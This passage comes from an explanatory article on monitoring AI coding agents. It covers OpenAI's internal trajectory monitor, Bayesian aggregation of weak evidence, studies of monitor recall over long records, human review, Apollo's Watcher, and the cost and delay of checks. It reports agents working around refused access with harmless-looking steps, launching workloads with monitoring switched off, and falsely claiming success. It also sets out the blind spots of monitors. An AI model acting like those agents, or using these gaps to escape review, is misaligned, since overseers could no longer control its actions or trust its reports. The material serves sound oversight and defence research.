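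The benefit of a monitor may depend heavily on how capable the agent is. Cadence raised the share of bugs fixed by 25 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but by less than five with GPT-5-mini, which already fixed 48% on its own and finished in about half as many steps. Nobody has shown whether safety monitors also help less with stronger agents. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but it may also get further with a harmful action before anything looks wrong.

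## OpenAI's internal monitoring: judging whole trajectories

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents gives one verdict on each whole session, after the session ends. The company described the system in March 2026, when it had been running for five months. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The monitor has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, which doesn't get tool results, or the reviewer in Codex Auto-review, which doesn't get hidden reasoning.

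OpenAI's internal monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent's behavior seems inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's rules, the monitor assigns a category and a severity, and alerts the teams that investigate. People read only the sessions that look problematic, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they see.

For the payment test, the monitor would see the contents of `.env`, the command that used the key and the pull request description that didn't mention it. If the agent had also written in its reasoning that the key looked live but the test needed one, the monitor could tell overeagerness from an honest mistake, which the other records wouldn't show. The charges would already have gone through by then, and if the agent had worked for another six hours after call 7, they could be six and a half hours old before anyone heard about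 them.

### The first five months

OpenAI's monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories by March. No real trajectory triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden plan. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of which came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

At this scale, the monitor is practical only if it raises very few false alarms. If it read 30 million trajectories in 150 days, or 200,000 a day, the moderate alerts would average about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce 2,000 a day, and the smaller StepSafe's 20% rate on harmless runs would produce 40,000.

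Most of the problems the monitor found were cases of overeagerness, in which agents were too willing to work around restrictions to reach the user's goal, especially when the wording of a request encouraged it. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction, some of which made its individual steps look harmless, before it settled on a permitted method. The review came too late to affect that session, but OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the agent's behavior. It rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't stop them.

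OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the share of misbehavior that its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is a useful check on recall. If there had been 30 such reports, for example, flagging all of them would imply recall of at least about 90% on similar cases, with 95% confidence. But employees report only what they notice, and those cases are probably easier to detect. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects. The absence of top-severity alerts could therefore mean that there were no such cases or that the monitor missed a few.

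The monitor also depends on reasoning that people and models can read, because some kinds of misbehavior are easier to recognize from the reasoning than from the actions. If a future model wrote down less of its reasoning, recall could fall, and the resulting drop in alerts would look like a drop in misbehavior.

### Coverage and later changes

A monitor can only catch problems in the sessions it receives. In March, OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. METR later estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was monitored as of July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). These figures don't prove that coverage fell, because the March figure was about coding agents and the two may count different traffic.

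The difference in coverage greatly affects recall, though. If harmful sessions are spread evenly and the monitor catches 90% of those it reads, it catches about 90% of all harmful sessions under OpenAI's coverage figure, but between 68% and 85% under METR's. Recall would be lower if harm is more common in unusual setups, which are also the most likely to go unmonitored.

METR's estimate came from a three-week exercise with access to OpenAI's code and staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

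In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had sometimes launched other workloads with monitoring switched off, as Zorz reported. The monitor still covered the agents, but not the workloads they had launched. OpenAI plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for every category of workload and to shut down any that fall short. Only alerts at the highest severity level page its security team immediately.

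By the end of that month, OpenAI's monitoring had several layers, and the reviewing model was only one of them. OpenAI lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal computations, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The company now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current internal traffic. Those tests could provide some of the evidence on recall that OpenAI lacked in March.

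### How weak evidence adds up

Reading the whole trajectory helps catch cumulative violations, but it can also reveal problems when the steps are unrelated. An agent might open a file the task doesn't need, skip a test it would normally run, and later describe a command vaguely. These steps do no damage, even together, but each is slight evidence that something is wrong, perhaps in code the reviewer hasn't examined closely.

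Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The evidence from one step is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a step occurs under misconduct with how often it occurs in honest work. If the steps are independent once we know which kind of run it is, a reviewer can multiply the ratios:

```
ratio for step i = P(step i | misconduct) / P(step i | honest work)

odds of misconduct, after reading
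    = odds before reading × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio n
```

Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each is twice as likely under misconduct. The combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. How worried the reviewer should be also depends on how common misconduct was to begin with:

| Steps read | Combined ratio | Chance of misconduct if it occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs | Chance if it occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs |
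|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| **5** | 32 | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| **10** | 1,024 | 51% | 1.0% |

A monitor that judges each step alone estimates a 0.2% chance of misconduct at each of the ten steps, which is too low to justify an alarm. If it read all ten steps together, it should put the chance at about 50%. If misconduct is much rarer to begin with, it remains unlikely even with a likelihood ratio of 1,024, but a 1% chance could still justify asking a person to look.

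A monitor with memory can also keep a running total as it checks each call, but after five steps its ratio is only 32, and it has to use that ratio to decide about the sixth.

The ordinary steps count as evidence too, and it is easy to forget them. Say 10% of steps look odd under misconduct and 5% look odd in honest work. An odd step is then twice as likely under misconduct, but an ordinary step is slightly more likely in honest work, with a ratio of 0.90/0.95. An honest run of 200 steps has ten odd ones on average. For a run with exactly ten:

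```
2^10 × (0.90 / 0.95)^190 ≈ 0.035
```

So this run is about 28 times as likely to be honest work as misconduct, even though it has as many odd steps as the suspicious-looking short run. A monitor that only counts odd steps will rate every run as more suspicious as it gets longer.

### When the clues have a common cause

The figure of 1,024 also depends on the steps being independent, and in coding work they often aren't. One strange line in a project's instructions can make an agent use strange commands all day.

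Suppose that in most projects a step looks odd half the time under misconduct and a quarter of the time in honest work. In one project in 100, however, an unusual setup makes every step look odd, whatever the agent is doing. The chances of ten odd steps in a row are then:

```
under misconduct:   0.99 × 0.5^10  + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01097
in honest work:     0.99 × 0.25^10 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01000

combined ratio ≈ 1.1
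```

Ten odd steps in a row are now almost no evidence of misconduct. Such runs are so rare in ordinary projects that nearly all of them come from unusual ones, where odd steps are no sign of misconduct. Yet a single odd step is almost twice as likely under misconduct (50.5% against 25.75%), so someone who measured the steps one by one and multiplied the results would overstate the evidence by a factor of several hundred.

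Milder dependence reduces the combined ratio less. If the first odd step has a ratio of 2 but each later one has a ratio of only 1.5, because the earlier steps already made it more likely, the combined ratio for ten steps is about 77.

This is a good argument for letting one monitor read the whole record instead of adding up scores for separate steps. A monitor that finds the strange line in the project's instructions can treat the ten odd commands as one piece of evidence, while a sum of step scores counts them ten times.

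### Deciding early costs recall

*Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) tested a monitor on desktop tasks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor caught 85% of harmful runs when it scored the full trajectory, but only 49% when it scored each step before the step ran. The gap was largely because honest early steps looked suspicious without context.

The step-by-step monitor could read the earlier steps, so its disadvantage comes mostly from having to judge each step before seeing the later ones. One suspicious-looking step is enough to flag an honest run, so the alarm threshold has to be set above the most suspicious step of almost every honest run.

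The result supports the conclusion that a monitor which must raise very few false alarms does better if it can wait before judging. It doesn't show that most sabotage is visible only in whole trajectories, because the two percentages don't measure how many harmful runs only one of the methods caught, and they come from a single pairing of agent and monitor. The full-trajectory monitor also had evidence from after the harm, which comes too late to prevent it. The test covered mouse clicks and keystrokes, so it is weak evidence about which monitor would spot sabotage in a diff.

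### Do long records hide what matters?

The calculations above describe how much evidence a trajectory contains. A language model reading the trajectory may not use that evidence well, and a longer trajectory could make it harder to do so.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) with an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They took harmless runs and inserted one of four violations, such as paying the wrong person or using money the user had set aside for something else, so that each harmful run had a harmless twin that differed only in the violation. They then padded the runs with irrelevant email and file searches, to lengths from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, and placed the violation near the beginning, middle or end.

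Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, read whole runs and scored them from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The main measure was the gap between the average scores for harmful runs and their harmless counterparts. A gap of zero means that, on average, the monitor can't tell them apart.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was reasonable in short runs and close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, some monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones. So besides overlooking the violation, the monitors found more to suspect in the padding, like the reviewer who collects odd steps and forgets the ordinary ones.

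The remedy was to split the job between two models. The first reads the full record and writes a short ledger of relevant facts, without judging them. The second reads only the ledger and gives the score. For the payment test, the ledger might contain four entries: the developer asked for a fix to a failing test, the agent read a file of passwords, it ran the test with a key from that file, and nobody had authorized the key. With this method, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap of more than 1.5 points for most of the violations, even in the longest runs.

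When a forbidden payment was split into several smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge the run in 80–100% of cases, depending on length, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with money laundering. Requesting a ledger, a neutral list of facts, avoided these refusals, but the list was sometimes so neutral that the second model didn't recognize the pattern either. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, gained little from the ledger on the more complex cases.

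Length may account for less of this than it appears to. For three of the four violations, more than half of the text in the longest runs was padding, and an agent that keeps making pointless searches might reasonably look strange, whereas a coding session usually gets long because there is more work to do. The comparison also somewhat favored the ledger. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate fact-finding prompt for each kind of violation, so the first model was told what to look for, while the ordinary monitor had a general prompt about suspicious behavior. The ordinary monitor was also told that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, which probably made it harder to notice a payment from the wrong budget. The models are also now at least a generation old.

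The study shows that a monitor given a vague question can fail when the record is long, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the ledger from the benefit of a more specific question. That distinction matters to a company because it can write specific questions about leaked passwords or disabled tests, but not about problems it hasn't thought of.

### Finding the decisions that matter

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built AgentMonBench, a newer benchmark that uses software projects and stronger models. It tests whether a monitor can find the decisions that a user would want to check. In the payment fix, one such decision, unrelated to the live key, was to charge the odd cent to the first person. That choice is reasonable, but nobody asked for it and the shop might have preferred another rule.

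The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | What the monitor reads | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| **SpecGAP** | Code and a task description with some requirements removed | Important behavior in the code that the description no longer covers |
| **SilentSwap** | Code with five altered behaviors and the original description | The alterations, all of which pass the project's existing tests |
| **FeedbackTrace** | The record of a real session up to the moment when the user objected | The decision that the user was about to object to |

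In one SilentSwap example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct now accepts answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its scores measure. In a FeedbackTrace example, an agent cleaning up a session was going to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

FeedbackTrace is the only part that tests how models read trajectories. Its 100 sessions come from real Python work, and human reviewers reached final agreement on 93 of them. Eight models read each session both as the original record and as what Sun and colleagues call an evidence-grounded behavior graph. The graph groups the record into units of what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded. It sorts these units by task, keeps them in order, and separates the current task from earlier ones. A fixed program does the sorting without calling a language model, and every item links to its source.

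The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Finding the decision, original record | Finding the decision, organized record | Finding the evidence, original record | Finding the evidence, organized record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
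| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **Kimi K3** | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Organizing the record raised the first score from 0.42 to 0.47 on average, and the second from 0.51 to 0.56. With 100 sessions, gains this modest could easily be noise for a single model. The combined results are more convincing because all eight models got better at finding the evidence, although they read the same sessions, so their results are not independent.

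The low scores are probably the more important result. Even with the whole record to read, the best model scored only about 0.5 for finding the decision. The benchmark doesn't prove that the record's length is to blame, because some of these decisions are matters of taste, and a monitor can't always predict what a particular user will dislike.

The organized version helped more on the two parts that use code. In SilentSwap, it raised or matched all three scores for all eight models, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose from 0.46 to 0.67. In SpecGAP, seven of the eight models improved on every score. But organizing the material doesn't always help. Most models scored lower with RepoGraph, an existing method for mapping the connections in a codebase, than with no map.

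FeedbackTrace is a limited test of oversight. It includes only decisions that a user noticed and complained about, so it leaves out those that no one noticed. Every session contains such a decision, so FeedbackTrace can't be used to measure how often a monitor would bother users in sessions where nothing was wrong. It also tests for choices that deserve a question, most of which are much less serious than a leak or sabotage.

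### People reading trajectories

In OpenAI's system, a person reads a trajectory only after a monitor has flagged it. That seems sensible, because people don't read long records very well either.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser, and its interface listed each action with summaries and screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

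The second study tried three ways to summarize a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text that cited its sources, and a checklist that compared the result with the requirements and listed the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative, and the checklist also took the longest. People's written explanations are more informative than the ranking, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still contain one bad step, which a summary is likely to leave out.

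For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
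| **Average time per result** | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| **Average time when the person caught an error** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Confidence when the person accepted a wrong result (1 to 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. The published averages imply they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The two extra correct judgments were about results that were right. People who accepted a wrong result also felt more certain about it.

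With only 12 participants, the estimates of these differences are all imprecise. The 95% interval for time saved on errors includes zero, and the one for false confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do for every task they delegate. This may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

There is less evidence about programmers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. It also cites interviews with 17 developers, who described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. Both findings are consistent with how people respond to permission prompts.

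The false confidence may have come partly from the check marks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. A monitor that writes a summary for an investigator could also repeat an agent's false claim, such as that the payment test passed. Linking the claim to its source would help only if the investigator opened the link, and the false confidence in this study arose even though links were available.

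## Apollo's Watcher: combining two units, and what each costs

Watcher checks a coding agent with two monitors, each covering a different unit. One judges individual tool calls before they run, and the other reads the session in the background. Apollo Research, which also tested Claude Code's auto mode, announced Watcher in February 2026 in *Apollo x Tailscale*. Watcher now works with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Apollo sells Watcher to companies and produced the test results below itself.

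Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, part of the product's documentation, gives a rule for dividing the work between two monitors. The blocking monitor handles any single action that could cause irreversible harm, and the background monitor, which Apollo calls a trailing monitor, handles problems that emerge over several turns.

| | Blocking monitor | Background monitor |
|---|---|---|
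| **What it judges** | One tool call, before it runs | The session so far |
| **Failures Apollo wants it to catch** | Leaked passwords and personal data, deleted files and databases, changes to live infrastructure, pushes without approval | Claims of success without testing, wrong diagnoses, ignored corrections, work beyond the request |
| **Time available** | Seconds, because the agent is waiting | Much longer, so it can use a stronger model |

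Apollo Research's original product description, *Watcher*, gives an example of the second kind. A user asks the agent to fix a login bug. The agent does, but it also reorganizes the session-handling code, rewrites the tests and reports that everything works. None of these edits is dangerous. The background monitor evaluates them together, scores the session 7 out of 10 for overreach and 6 for claiming success too early, and reminds the agent what the user asked for. Apollo says agents generally follow such reminders but gives no figures.

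### Which calls reach the strong model

The blocking monitor works in stages, like auto mode's two-stage filter. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, fixed rules settle 55% of actions in the company's own traffic. A small, fast model scores the rest. It can approve an action but can't block one, and it passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for a final decision. In a 200-action session at these rates, the rules would settle 110 actions, the small model would approve 78, and the stronger model would decide 12.

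The strong model scores each call from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and the user chooses the score at which Watcher blocks the call or asks the developer. Reading `.env` for no good reason is a 5, while exposing passwords or sending money without clear permission is a 9. The score also includes harm that is likely to follow. If planted instructions have taken over an agent and it tries to read `.env`, the monitor can block the read before anything leaks, because the next step probably will leak something.

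In the payment test, Watcher's default settings would have approved call 6 without scoring it, because the call only read a file. Call 7 sent real charges, and the strong model should have blocked it if it recognized that they were real. But call 7 looked like an ordinary test run, and it would have reached the strong model only if the small model had flagged it.

Coverage also depends on the coding agent. With Claude Code, Watcher evaluates every tool call. With Codex, it rules only on calls for which Codex requests approval, so most work inside the sandbox runs without a verdict.

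### Apollo's test results

Apollo measured recall by inserting failures of known severity into real coding sessions, which produced 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. It measured cost and delay separately, on 7,500 calls from its own recent work.

| Version | Recall, severity 8–10 | False alarms, severity 1–3 | Added cost | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 92.9% | None | 3–5% | 6–8% |
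| **Lite** | 88.4% | Under 1% | 1–3% | 8–12% |

The default version flagged every case of severity 9 or 10, so all its misses in this group were severity 8. If the three levels were equally common, its recall at severity 8 would be about 79%. The table also leaves out severities 4 to 7, which probably include most of the cases where reasonable people would disagree about whether to block.

Apollo chose the models, thresholds and context by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the monitor will probably do somewhat worse on new cases than it did here. The labels are another weakness. A researcher labeled just over 100 harmful steps by hand, and Apollo then used language models to produce thousands more labels in the same style. If those models miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor, the test won't reveal it.

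The figures cover only the blocking monitor. Apollo Research has also studied how well models score whole trajectories they are given. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models on five kinds of failure, and *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tests changes to the monitor's instructions on 1,094 trajectories. Neither paper examines whether Watcher chooses the right sessions to review, a question that has become more important since the product changed.

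### The background review now depends on the blocking check

In the original version, the background monitor read part of the session at regular intervals and scored nine kinds of failure, including those in the login example. Apollo Research later replaced the default list with nine kinds of security harm, such as exposed passwords and insecure code.

By December 2026 the schedule had also changed. Watcher still writes short summaries of sessions, but the thorough background check, called Deep Review, starts automatically only if the session has been quiet for an hour and the strong model has scored at least one tool call 7 or higher. A session gets at most one such review every 24 hours, and the result doesn't go back to the agent.

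Requiring a high score saves money, but it undermines the reason for having a second unit. An agent that fixes the wrong bug and claims success may never make a call that scores 7, yet Apollo's documentation assigns these failures to the background review. Some cumulative violations could be missed in the same way. The strong model can use earlier steps to recognize one, but it never scores the last step if the small model approves that step.

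The two monitors can therefore miss the same problem. If the small model had let call 7 through as a routine test, the payment session would probably not have had a Deep Review unless someone requested one. A team could reduce this risk by also requesting reviews of a random sample of sessions without high scores. This would take fairly little compute, because reading a session once takes much less than reading it repeatedly.

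### The cost of reading

Suppose a session has 200 tool calls, and each call with its result adds 1,000 tokens. At every check, the monitor reads the whole history from the beginning. If it checks after every 20 calls, it reads 20,000 tokens the first time, 40,000 the second and 200,000 the tenth. For *N* calls of *L* tokens with a check every *m* calls, the total is:

```
tokens read = mL + 2mL + 3mL + … + NL
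            = N(N + m)L / 2m
```

The formula assumes that *m* divides *N* evenly and that the agent never shortens the history. It leaves out the monitor's own instructions and output.

Providers charge less when a model rereads text that they have recently stored for it, a feature called prompt caching. The monitor pays full price for each token once, or *NL* in total. If repeated text costs a fraction *c* of the full price, the total becomes:

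```
full-price equivalent = NL + c × N(N − m)L / 2m
```

The last column below uses a fraction of one tenth and assumes that storage is free and never expires.

| When the monitor reads | Number of reads | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At every call** | 200 | 20.1 million | 2.19 million |
| **Every 20 calls** | 10 | 1.1 million | 290,000 |
| **Once at the end** | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

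Without caching, a monitor that reads at every call costs about 100 times as much as one that reads once. With caching, it costs about 11 times as much, and checking every 20 calls costs only 45% more than a single read. The gap widens in longer sessions, because doubling the session from 200 to 400 calls doubles the cost of a single read but roughly quadruples the number of tokens read by a monitor that checks every call.

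These assumptions fit a fairly long session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The average session had 101 tool calls, and a tenth of sessions had 176 or more. The median step added 857 new tokens with Claude Code and 886 with Codex. The mean was higher, at roughly 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, because some steps added far more. All the totals above rise in proportion to *L*.

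### Current cache prices

Repeated text still commonly costs a tenth of the full price, but it now costs less on some models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a tenth as the usual rate, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. In November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed a tenth for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, and a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. At a twentieth, the cost of checking every call falls from 2.19 million full-price equivalents to about 1.2 million.

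However, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 2 times for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

The shortest storage option, five minutes, may not last until the next check. The agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded made 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of working time, or about one every 23 seconds. At that pace, the 20 calls between checks take nearly eight minutes. But the average includes some very slow commands, and many sessions move faster.

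With Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 per million input tokens, the reading for the 200-call session would cost:

| When the monitor reads | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| **At every call** | $40.20 | $4.48 (five-minute storage) |
| **Every 20 calls** | $2.20 | $0.98 (one-hour storage) |
| **Once at the end** | $0.40 | No benefit |

A review that can wait is eligible for Anthropic's 50% discount on batch processing, which would reduce the last figure to $0.20.

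The coding agent also rereads its history at every step. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, reading accounted for about 89% of the agents' costs. A monitor that used the same model and read the same text at every step would therefore nearly double the bill.

Watcher's 3–5% is much lower mainly because the strong model checks few calls. If its 12 checks were evenly spaced and each covered the full history, it would read 1.3 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. The small model adds to that total, but in the original version it read only the user's last message.

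A monitor can also leave out part of the record. Apollo found that removing tool results made its monitor only slightly worse and saved most of the tokens. Removing the agent's own messages made the monitor worse by a larger amount. Anthropic's results for auto mode suggest the opposite, but the two companies used different test cases and models, so a team that wants to save tokens this way should test the effect on its own monitor.

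The cheapest schedule may also have lower recall in very long sessions. *Classifier context rot* found that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were placed before the original record. Repeating the monitor's instructions throughout the record partly solved the problem.

### Seconds of waiting or actions already taken

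The added wait for a blocking monitor is:

```
added wait = number of calls × share checked × seconds per check
```

Published times per check vary by more than a factor of ten. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports an average of 1.2 seconds for its model-based judge. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured 1.57 seconds for a small specialized model, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own step. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a model judges critical system calls. Its checks raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds, or about six seconds for each of the 7.8 decisions per task, and raised the cost by 38%. *StateMirror* (2026) found median times of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds for models that checked every action for made-up details.

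If a model checked all 200 calls, the added waits would be:

| Check | Seconds per check | Added to 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| ***Agent-Sentry*, model-based judge** | 1.2 | 4 minutes |
| **Chen and colleagues** | 1.57 | 5 minutes |
| **Approver in *Shall We Approve?*** | 3.3 | 11 minutes |
| ***AgentBouncer*** | About 6 | 21 minutes |
| **Models tested in *StateMirror*** | 14.5–17.7 | 48–59 minutes |

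The systems ran on different hardware and judged different kinds of action, so the table is not a ranking. At 23 seconds per call, the session would take about 77 minutes. An hour's wait would be hard to justify for routine work, though four minutes is easy to accept.

Sending a smaller share of calls to a judge model can reduce delay more than using a faster model. *Agent-Sentry* uses its judge for only 3.1% of action decisions and settles the rest with quick checks on where data came from. At that rate, 200 calls would wait about seven seconds in total, although its test tasks were short, averaging two such actions each. Watcher's 6–8% delay would add about five or six minutes to the 77-minute session. Its Lite version is cheaper but adds more delay, so a team has to measure both cost and delay.

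For a background review, the important figure is how much the agent does before the review arrives. With a check every *m* calls, a harmful call at a random point has (*m* − 1)/2 later calls behind it on average when the check begins:

| Review | Average later calls | Most later calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Every 20 calls** | 9.5 | 19 |
| **Once after 200 calls** | 99.5 | 199 |

The harmful call has also run by then. If the agent keeps working during a one-minute review, it makes another two or three calls before anyone can respond.

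Watcher's current Deep Review takes even longer. If call 50 is the harmful one, the agent needs another 58 minutes to finish the session, and Watcher then waits for an hour of inactivity, so the review starts almost two hours after the harm. OpenAI's internal review would come somewhat sooner, because it happens within 30 minutes of the end of a session.

In *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, the UK AI Security Institute found that a weaker monitor acting before execution gave more safety than its best monitor acting afterwards.

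### What the team can undo

A delay in review is acceptable mainly when someone can still repair the damage after the review arrives. If the action is reversible, people usually lose only the time needed to undo it and redo the work that followed. A late review can't prevent the main harm from an irreversible action.

Suppose an agent is editing the function that splits a bill, in a project where version control has saved the previous version. One edit in 100 is wrong, and a background monitor checks every 20 calls. After an edit, the agent spends about 220 seconds making an average of 9.5 more calls before the next check. Even if it has to repeat all that work when an edit is wrong, the expected loss is only 2.2 seconds per edit. A blocking check that takes 3.3 seconds per edit would use more time than it saved, even if it caught every mistake.

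Now suppose the agent wants to upload a file to a public website, and one such upload in 10,000 contains customer records. If each leak takes the company 100 hours to deal with, the expected loss is 36 seconds per upload. The same 3.3-second check is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 9% of the leaks, ignoring time lost to false alarms. A review ten minutes later could help the company warn its customers sooner, but couldn't retrieve copies others had already made.

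The numbers in these examples are invented, so a company should use its own. The harm to customers could also far exceed the company's 100 hours of work, which would strengthen the case for blocking.

Apollo used similar reasoning to choose what its blocking monitor should handle. A security flaw in new code can often wait for a check on the pull request, and a false claim about research results can wait seconds or minutes, but private data on its way to the public internet has to be stopped immediately. Anthropic similarly lets most project edits skip auto mode's classifier because they can be undone.

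Apollo's one exception is that an easily undone action can still score 7 or higher if it is strong evidence that the agent is no longer following the user's wishes. Undoing the action would leave the same agent free to do something worse.

An action can also become harder to undo as the agent works. In the leaked-password example, stopping the agent no longer helped after the push. Similarly, an edit is harder to undo once the agent has built 150 more changes on it.

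Teams can sometimes make an action reversible in advance. If a company backs up a database before the agent changes it, and the agent can't reach the backup, a later review may still catch a bad deletion in time to repair it. A backup can't undo an upload of customer records, so that action still needs a blocking check.
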